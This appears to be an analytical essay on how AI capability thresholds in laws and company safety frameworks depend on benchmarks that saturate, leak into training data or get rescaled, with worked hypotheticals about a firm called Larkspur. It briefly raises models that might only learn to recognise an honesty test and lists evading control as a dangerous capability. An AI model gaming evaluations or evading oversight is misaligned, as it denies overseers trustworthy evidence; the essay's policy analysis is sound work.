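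For biological weapons, Larkspur might define one tier as models that can help a novice plan an experiment and the next as models that can help a novice fix a failed experiment. It would then need tests to distinguish the two. If the company promised only to weigh all the evidence, its framework would not meet this standard, even if the promise was sincere.

Fully assessing every model would be wasteful for a developer that releases several similar ones a year, so the code offers lighter duties, including an exemption from independent outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must generally have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out. None of the new model's scores on relevant, lightweight benchmarks may exceed the reference model's by more than "a negligible margin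 of error". The developer must also have no other reason to expect more risk, such as a change in the model's design or weaker safeguards.

The rule resembles G42's comparison with a cleared model, but it requires a full assessment of the reference model. This mostly prevents many small increases from adding up to a large one, as could happen if each new model served as the reference for the next.

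Suppose Larkspur's new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and Larkspur compares them on five benchmarks. On each benchmark, chance alone will put the new model ahead about half the time. If the five results are independent, the new model will score no higher than the reference model on all five only about 3% of the time. A strict reading of the rule, with no margin of error, would therefore deny the lighter duties to nearly every model that should qualify for them.

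If two equally able models each answer a different random set of 400 questions from a benchmark and score near 50%, the gap between their scores typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions reduces this variation, but a developer that allowed a 3.5-point margin on every test could still accept a model that was better in every area tested. The code softens the rule by letting developers disregard minor increases that don't meaningfully raise the risk. Someone therefore has to judge which increases are minor, and the developer has a financial interest in that judgment.

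The developer runs the benchmarks and makes the first judgement, then explains it in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can ask for more information or evaluate the model itself. Under the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is roughly 15 times California's maximum for one violation. The code is voluntary, so the fine would be for breaching the Act, and providers that don't sign the code have to show their compliance in some other way.

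### Adding a checker

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of 22 July, builds on California's arrangement. Large developers would have to identify their own risk thresholds, assess their models against them, publish a framework and comply with it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review the requirements every year. Each developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other.

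Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessment by licensed verifiers. An organisation seeking a licence would propose its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Congress would not name a test or a score. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not pointed out the problem.

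The verifiers would apply an unusual standard. The bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if people expected it to bring $20 billion in benefits. A capability threshold would flag the same model whatever its benefits, and would require safeguards before anyone weighed the benefits against the risk. The bill's test may better describe what society wants, but the estimates of both benefits and risk are guesses, and a developer could easily find an optimistic estimate of the benefits.

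Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a later revision of the FRONTIER Act with two other federal proposals. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none was law by early December. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had asked for the government to have a similar power but warned against making it too broad.

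California's next attempt is AB 1, introduced on 7 December. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, and OES could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident. The duties in her summary depend on a company's spending and on when a model is used or released, not on a test score.

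AB 1 also restores the term "dangerous capability" from the July 2025 text of SB 53, which defined it as the capacity to do any of four things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading control. The legislature later merged the term into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He notes that it lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and treats *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk in itself.

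An evaluator inside the company could settle some questions that outsiders can't. If Larkspur's model scored 67% without web access and 73% with it, the evaluator could see both results and ask why the company had chosen the lower score.

A federal law could still displace California's laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. At the other extreme, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a federal bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. That ban would depend entirely on a capability threshold that no existing test was designed to detect.

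### Limiting the pace instead

California's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, would regulate how quickly developers can use AI to improve AI. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the bill's two main limits, both of which would start on 1 April 2027. The first caps the percentage of a company's computing that it may use for frontier research and development. The second is a waiting period after a model's weights last changed, during which the developer could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

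The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. It applies the limits to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Neither limit depends on an evaluation score. A regulator would need only the amount of training compute, the company's spending and computing records, and the date the weights changed, which are easier to prove in court than a model's ability. The waiting period also discourages slight retraining, which would restart it.

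From July 2027, OES could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz reads this as allowing full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a digest of the sponsor's announcement, adds that OES would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Developers would also publish monthly reports, which according to Lifland and colleagues would cover their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

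A speed limit on AI progress would make measurement much more important. If OES, or a federal regulator under the SAFE AI Act, forbade progress at more than twice the earlier rate, it would have to prove that a company had exceeded that limit. Even METR's long study of Anthropic produced a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. A company accused on that evidence could reasonably reply that it might have been well under the limit. Companies would also have a strong reason to test their best models half-heartedly.

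The waiting period is easier to enforce, but Lifland and colleagues found a serious flaw in its exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A new small model can be better than an old large one. If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, a new model just under the limit would match a six-month-old model trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations, or a year-old model trained with 10^26. A longer wait would therefore make the exempt model more attractive, because the large models the company was allowed to use would be older. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

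They support the bill and hope, optimistically, that it could gain about a year. But they worry that it may come too late, and that developers could count operations in whichever way makes their research share look smallest. Start-ups could also do research with a leading company's new model and pass on the results. Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Fines could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. If that percentage is more than trivial, the penalty would be far heavier than SB 53's.

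A percentage cap also wouldn't stop research computing from growing along with a company's total computing. Suppose a cap forced a company to halve the share of computing it spends on research while its total computing tripled each year, as in Anthropic's example. Its research computing would return to the original amount in under eight months. The cap would still slow the company down, since it would have half the research computing it would otherwise have had, but OES would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount steady.

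#### What a waiting period delays

Anthropic had started its own waiting period a week before Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators placed inside AI companies, slow the use of AI to improve AI, and control the overall pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. He also reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

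Anthropic's wait, unlike SB 27's, has a capability trigger, because it covers only models that advance the frontier. Anthropic has to decide which models meet that condition. A model that was slightly worse than its predecessor on general tests but much better at AI research could be classified either way.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He asked readers to imagine six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement took off. With a wait of up to 14 days for each generation, the total delay would be at most 84 days.

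The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work twice as fast, then during the 14-day wait they would do work that would take seven days with the new model, so the wait would delay them by only seven days. In general, a wait of L days delays research by L(1 − 1/s) days, where s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If s is 2, six waits of 14 days would delay research by about six weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months. The benefit of a waiting period therefore depends mostly on the size of each jump in research ability, and it is greatest for large jumps, which people most want to slow down.

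Even a short wait gives safety staff time to examine a new model before the developer uses it to help build the next one. Fourteen days may be enough to find an obvious fault, though METR usually needs at least one or two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation.

#### Using the score to steer

In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested using test scores differently, to adjust rules on how companies use their computing. One option in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. The government would measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including some private tests, and change the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

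A score used this way can be wrong without doing much damage. If the index overstated progress by two points, the government might set a percentage slightly too high and correct it at the next review. With a fixed threshold, an error of the same size could block a release or allow a dangerous one. But companies would still have a reason to keep their scores low, and the government would need access to their unreleased models to know how far capabilities had advanced.

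Another option would cap the ability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested enforcing this capability limit by date, with a wait of perhaps nine months after training. At the old rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, scores would rise about 10 points in nine months, which would be easy to see. They would rise only about half a point in Anthropic's 14 days, much less than the uncertainty around one model's score.

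They would prefer a system that limits the risk itself, if somebody could run it well. Third-party assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the law might require, in their example, "less than 1% existential risk per month". A risk of exactly 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, so the example is much less strict than it first appears. They acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

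They also thought that the US government could already require some form of pacing with essentially no further preparation. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog disputed that the law allows this, arguing that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability caps, and that the Supreme Court had recently refused to stretch an emergency-powers law to cover tariffs. If that is right, Congress would have to act first, which makes the blanks in SB 27 more important.

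| Rule or proposal | What is measured | Who measures it | Number in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ability, against the developer's own thresholds | Developer | No score |
| EU code, tiers | Ability, against the developer's own tiers | Developer, with reports to the AI Office | No score |
| EU code, lighter duties | Benchmark scores, against a safe reference model | Developer, with reports to the AI Office | The reference model's scores |
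| FRONTIER Act, July text | Ability, against the developer's own thresholds, and the balance of benefit and risk | Developer, auditors and licensed verifiers | No score |
| SB 27, April 2027 limits | Share of computing, and time since the weights changed | Developer, with independent verification later | Left blank |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Whether a model advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days, but no score |

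### A federal test with unpublished criteria

The US government already examines some models before release, under rules that the public can't read. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) traces this practice to an executive order of June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result licensing in practice.

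The White House later announced its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but did not release it publicly, as *AISN #79* reported in August (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework sets a threshold score, describes a threshold in words or only lists things for officials to consider.

The government could keep its test questions private and still publish the ability it is looking for, who decides whether a model has it, and what happens if it does, as OpenAI does with its Critical level. Keeping the questions private is sensible because a developer can't train a model to do badly on a weapons test it has never seen, and published questions could help a weapon-maker. But without the other information, a company can't prepare safeguards before its model reaches a threshold, and nobody can check whether the government treats two companies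 with similar models alike, which matters a great deal when one decision can take a product off the market.

SB 53 has almost the opposite problem. Anyone can read the company's thresholds, but usually only the company can see how the model did.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If a state fines companies for failing to follow their own frameworks, the safest framework for a company to publish is one that rules out as little as possible. A promise to delay a release if a model scores 70% on an evaluation is much easier to break than a promise to consider all the relevant evidence.

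SB 53 makes this worse because its good-faith defence covers what a company says about its compliance, but not a failure to comply. Suppose Larkspur's testers honestly record 67%, and a month later somebody finds that a broken tool had lowered the score, which should have been 73%. Larkspur's claim that the model was below the threshold was reasonable at the time, but the release may still have violated its framework. A framework written in general terms would not have exposed Larkspur to that argument.

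xAI's decision to replace its numerical ceilings with an overall judgement fits the pattern. This isn't proof, since the ceilings were poor measures of danger and xAI was also adopting terms from the EU code. The fine alone was probably too small to explain the change. Heavier penalties would give companies a stronger reason to be vague, and the combination to avoid is a large fine for breaking a promise that a company is free not to make.

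One remedy is to require more detail from developers. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required them to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, but the enacted law contains neither requirement. California may still be able to obtain some of this detail in practice, since *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would let a regulator insist on such detail, and the EU code already calls for it in the form of measurable tiers.

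AB 1's approach relies less on the company's promise. If the law requires a risk assessment and a state evaluator can watch the company carry it out, a loosely worded framework gives the company less protection. SB 27 goes further by putting the limits in the statute, where a developer can't rewrite them. The legislature then has to choose the numbers, which is still the hardest part, as the blanks in SB 27 show.

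Amodei places some hope in competition. He describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He writes that rivals then become much more interested in that practice. This may well work for practices that applicants notice, but a precise threshold in virology is probably not one of them. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if its precise threshold delays its launch.

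Another defense of SB 53's low maximum fine is that it keeps companies candid while the state learns which thresholds make sense, because a company risks little by publishing a number that later proves wrong. But the company also gains little by publishing one. Under the EU's reference-model rule, by contrast, a developer that has tested a model thoroughly and kept good benchmark scores can use them to avoid an outside evaluation of its next model, which a developer that has published only general assurances can't do.

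## What happens when the test is retired or rescaled

Old benchmark scores help a developer only while models still score differently on the benchmark. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but a law or company policy can stay in force much longer.

Saturation is one of six ways a rule can lose its test. The questions may turn out to be faulty, or the answers may turn out to have leaked into models' training data. The maintainer may stop running or updating the test. A new version may give the same model a different score. Or the company may drop the risk from its policy, so that the test still works but no promise depends on it. Several of these problems often occur together, because as models approach the top of a test, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they still get wrong.

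### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to help judge whether a model had reached the Medium level in the Model Autonomy category of its first Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task. They rejected 68.3%, mostly because the bug report was too vague or the hidden tests would fail a correct fix. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

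This repair also raised scores. With the best openly available scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one, so it would have crossed a 25% threshold only after the change. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the increase came at least partly from removing impossible tasks, not just from keeping easy ones. Changing the scaffold had an even larger effect than changing the version. On a shorter edition of the test, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

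By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task had never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

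OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a setting from the release notes of Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the hidden tests required that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

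Together, these faults would have made any high threshold unreliable. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the test, so a model that had not been trained on the answers would have had trouble scoring much above 84%. If a company had committed to act at a score of 90%, a very capable model might never have triggered the commitment, while a weaker model that had memorized the answers might have.

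OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit led by AI agents then found 200 broken tasks, while human reviewers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

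Some of those faults must have raised scores. A result of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but human reviewers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Reviewers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was that the tests were too weak to detect an incomplete fix. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 broken tasks with a different main fault, perhaps by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. Because some faults lower the score and others raise it, moving an old threshold by a few points won't correct for them.

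No safety commitment lapsed when OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Under its first framework, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, and the company had warned in 2024 that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that level. The 2025 framework abolished the Medium level, made AI self-improvement a main category, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of risks for further research. OpenAI dropped the test about ten months after abolishing the level that the test was meant to track.

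OpenAI named no single replacement test for judging autonomy. It says it is building private coding tests, and it points to GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI says coding results inform decisions under its safety framework, but it can no longer plot new models on the same trend line as older ones, which makes it harder to judge how quickly the models are improving.

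Other organisations still run the retired test, in slightly different forms. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but continues to track it. It uses only the 484 tasks that work on its own systems, and it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A model that passes 400 of those 484 tasks and no others scores 82.6% on Epoch AI's version and 80% on the full 500-task test. If a policy set a threshold of 82% on SWE-bench Verified without specifying the version, the company could determine whether the model reached it by choosing which version to use.

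### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench, the test in Magic's policy, was designed to prevent leaks. It collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends. This works only as long as the maintainers keep adding problems. The sixth release has 1,055 problems, dated up to April 2025, and a model trained in 2026 could have seen all of them.

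Magic's commitment depends on this test. The clause that METR quotes sets the threshold at 50% but doesn't specify which release of the test or which range of problem dates to use. A model might score 60% on the whole collection, much of which it has seen before, and 45% on the newest problems. Magic would have to start its full set of dangerous-capability tests if the threshold applied to the whole collection, but not if it applied only to the newest problems.

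The clause would still work if the maintainers stopped updating the test, because the problems are public and Magic could keep running them. Leaked answers would only make a model more likely to cross the threshold. Leading models were already scoring well above 50% in early 2025, so any competitive coding model Magic trained now would almost certainly do the same. Magic's promise to run the full tests on models that reach the threshold therefore applies, in effect, to every serious model it trains.

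That isn't a bad result for a rule that only starts further testing, because being out of date doesn't make the test miss any dangerous models.

### METR's time-horizon suite

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks. By that autumn, METR was warning that most of those tasks took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already complete many of them. In January 2026 it released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228.

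The horizons of older models changed as well. These are some of the new estimates from METR, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A company with a threshold at three hours would have found GPT-5 well below it in December and above it in January, though the model had not changed. The new figure was within METR's old 95% interval for GPT-5, 68 to 281 minutes, so the first estimate was not simply wrong. Most of the other new estimates were also within the old intervals, although the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was just below.

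METR re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, the earliest ones would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Anyone who wants to compare a new model with one of the other 19 has to use an old score from a different set of tasks.

The new version also made progress look faster. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises the rate from about 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it also measured the two trends on somewhat different sets of models. ErnestScribbler found that changing the human times hardly affects the doubling time, but changing the tasks evidently matters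 more. If a regulator had limited how fast time horizons could grow, this update to the test would have made companies appear to speed up by about a quarter.

METR revised its figures again on 3 March, this time to correct a curve-fitting mistake. On 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Version 1.1 was then 99 days old. METR could not have determined whether a model had reached a 24-hour threshold, even though such a threshold would still have looked precise.

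The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure", relied on longer tasks, which are expensive to prepare. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee. At the update's estimated doubling time of about 3.6 months, raising the longest task from 32 hours to 128 (two doublings) would keep a suite useful for only about seven more months.

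Scoring is a difficulty, as well as length. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Models are therefore likely to master automatically scored tasks first. The tasks that remain difficult include designing a useful evaluation, which METR's staff had to grade themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. Such tests give more realistic results, but a score based on graders' opinions gives a company or a court much less of the certainty that made a numerical threshold attractive.

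These revisions didn't change whether any threshold had been crossed. Anthropic, Magic and xAI chose other tests for their numerical rules, and the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't mention time horizons. But the revisions weakened the evidence available to people making judgements, including Anthropic's staff, who had run out of useful public tests for their threshold on AI research.

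### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI revised the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 with much less disruption. It switched to a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values for each model and uses the benchmark results to work out how likely each value is. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. For example, it can now calculate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

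Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores changed by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no frontier model's score changed notably. One point is about a month of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

A month can still matter if a model is close to the threshold, and it matters more if the rule depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year and gained 27.6 in the past year, which is 1.97 times as fast. If a new method raises only the latest model's score by one point, the gain becomes 28.6 and the ratio becomes 2.04. The company would have passed a threshold of 2 without any change in its research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was about this close to its research threshold, but Anthropic used its own version of the index, so Epoch AI's revision did not directly affect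 whether it had crossed. None of the state laws uses the published index, and neither do the numerical rules of Anthropic, Magic and xAI.

The scores stayed so close together partly because Epoch AI kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But Epoch AI says it may revisit these reference points as it adds models and benchmarks. If it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100 and GPT-5 to 200, each point on the old scale would equal five on the new one, and Claude Fable 5.2 would go from 174 to 320. The index would be as accurate as before, but a law that still covered every model scoring at least 174 would now cover models it was meant to exclude, down to about 145 on the old scale, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025.

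Combining many benchmarks doesn't entirely protect the index from saturation either. The formula never predicts a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect result as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) draws attention to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of 99.9% for a model whose capability is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% for one 44 points above. Changing the cut-off from 99.9% to 99.99% would therefore raise the capability implied by a perfect result by 11 points. The model's final score would normally move much less, because the index also takes account of its other results, but the effect could grow as models get perfect results on more benchmarks.

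Epoch AI also requires at least four of a model's adjusted benchmark results to be between 10% and 90% before it includes the model in the index. If the best model scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, it would have no score until someone ran it on harder tests. A law based on the index would then cover weaker models but have no score for the best one.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

A company can also remove a threshold while the tests for it still work. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion as well as cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and now relies on measures such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning.

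This time OpenAI dropped a commitment along with the category. Its old framework barred it from releasing a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. OpenAI was not holding back any model on those grounds when it made the change, since it had rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, only Medium. But the new framework would not require OpenAI to do anything about a worrying persuasion score, even if a future model reached the old High level.

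California's SB 53 would not fill such a gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include large-scale persuasion. The EU's code of practice does require its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code later in 2025, so after giving up its own threshold, it accepted a broader duty to examine a similar risk, at least for models it sells in Europe.

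### One clause under three changes

Suppose that a university laboratory maintains Larkspur's 200-question test, and that Larkspur's framework contains this clause:

"If a model answers 70% or more of the questions correctly, Larkspur will not release it until outside testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to get weapons advice from it."

Larkspur's latest model answers 126 questions correctly, or 63%, so the company can release it without the extra testing.

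The laboratory then loses its funding and takes the questions and its marking service offline. Larkspur's next model is much better at biology, but it gets no score, so it can't reach 70%. On a literal reading, Larkspur may release it at once. The promise is still in the framework but can never apply again. California's Attorney General would have difficulty suing, because Larkspur has done everything the clause requires.

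A small change in the wording would reverse this outcome. If the clause allowed release without outside testing "only if the model scores below 70%", it would have the same effect as the original while the test exists. Once the test is gone, no model could qualify for the exception, and Larkspur would have to send every new model to the outside testers.

Now suppose the laboratory keeps its funding but finds that 40 answers in its marking key are wrong, and that Larkspur's 63% model was marked wrong on all 40 of those questions. When the laboratory removes them, the model's score rises to 126 out of 160, or 79%, and the clause applies. The laboratory later adds 100 harder questions, of which the model answers 20 correctly. Its score falls to 146 out of 260, or 56%, and the clause stops applying. Each percentage is correct for the same model on a different version of the test. Larkspur's framework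 doesn't specify a version, so the head of safety has to choose one, and the launch date gives her a reason to prefer the version that gives 56%.

Finally, suppose the test never changes but models improve until every one of them answers at least 190 questions correctly. Every release then triggers the clause. If Larkspur releases six models a year, it must arrange 24 weeks of outside testing, even for models that add nothing new. This protects the public better than a clause that never applies, but the score no longer helps anyone decide which models need the most attention. A model that knows the textbooks well might get 96%, and so might one that could guide a novice through a failed experiment. Larkspur will also want to avoid the expense, and it can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval.

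Saturation has the opposite effect on a rule like xAI's former ceiling on lying. If nearly all models learned to pass the honesty test, the ceiling would no longer hold back any release. That would be welcome if the models had become honest in general, but they might only have learned to recognise the test.

### When the threshold is in words

If Larkspur's threshold were "the model can give a novice the kind of help a trained biologist could give", none of these changes to the test would affect it. The laboratory's closure, for example, would not change whether a model could give such help.

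The head of safety would find it harder to tell whether a model is dangerous, though. A 30% score once let her rule that out in an afternoon. Without the test, she would have to pay for a laboratory trial, ask experts to judge the model, or reason from its results in other subjects, all of which leave more room for her own opinion. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether her decisions are consistent over time. They could once have noticed that she delayed a model that scored 73% one year and released a similar one that scored 78% the next, but judgements based on different evidence are difficult to compare.

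The effect of the missing evidence again depends on how the commitment is worded. If Larkspur has promised to act once it concludes that a model has reached the threshold, it can go ahead with the release while it is uncertain. If it has promised to show that each model is below the threshold, as Anthropic had when it released Claude Opus 4, it has to add protections when it can't show this.

### When another model is the yardstick

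G42's policy and the EU's rule on safe reference models seem less exposed to these problems, because they compare two models instead of using a fixed number. If a test becomes harder, both models should get lower scores. But the comparison works only if both have taken the same test.

When a test is retired, the developer has to run the old model and the new one on a replacement. A company that has kept its own reference model can do this. G42 compares its models with another organisation's, which may no longer be available. METR had to leave out some older models when it updated its time horizons because they were no longer available.

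A new version can also produce a false comparison if one model's score still comes from the old version. Suppose o3 is the reference model and a developer's new model has a horizon of 110 minutes on version 1.1 of METR's suite. The new model looks more capable than o3 if it is compared with o3's old figure of 94 minutes, and so doesn't qualify for lighter treatment. It does qualify if it is compared with o3's revised figure of 121 minutes. Only the second comparison is fair, because both scores come from version 1.1, but both o3 figures are public and have the same name.

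Saturation is more dangerous here because it makes very different models look alike. By Epoch AI's formula, a reference model at 174 on the index should score about 99.75% on ARC-AGI. A new model at 202, two years ahead at the recent rate of progress, should score more than 99.99%. A developer could easily call that gap of about a quarter of a percentage point "a negligible margin of error" under the EU code. The code also tells developers to consider other reasons to expect more risk, and a conscientious developer would surely notice two years of progress. But if the developer relied mainly on saturated benchmarks, the new model could get lighter duties meant for models no more dangerous than the old one.

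A provider that wants to rebut the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk has the reverse problem. On a saturated benchmark, even a clearly weaker model scores almost the same as the leading models, so the provider would have to find a harder test on which its model does badly.

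## Writing a threshold that outlasts its test

Lawmakers and lenders faced this problem long before AI. Safety regulations, drug laws and loan contracts often refer to a standard or index that somebody else maintains, and they can stay in force after that standard or index changes or ends. Lawyers have several ways to deal with this, most of which could be adapted to AI tests.

### Freezing a test or following it

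A law can give an outside document legal force by naming it, without copying out its text. Lawyers call this *incorporation by reference*. US toy safety rules, for example, rely on a standard written by ASTM, a private standards organisation.

A *static* reference adopts one dated edition of a document, while a *dynamic* reference adopts whichever edition is current. References in US federal regulations have to be static. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), an agency must give the document's title, date and edition, and later revisions are not included. Courts often read a statute's reference to a specific document as static too, unless the legislature has clearly chosen otherwise. Congress sometimes chooses a dynamic reference, as in US drug law, which relies on standards that a private organisation publishes and revises.

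The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on their procedures. A draft report for ACUS (2011) defends static references because companies can tell what the law requires, the public can comment on each change, and the agency has to judge each new edition itself. The agency's review matters because an organisation that wrote a good standard may later write a worse one.

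But static references go out of date. Standards organisations typically revise their work every few years, and some agencies have started updating a regulation but had a newer edition come out before they finished. AI tests can change much faster.

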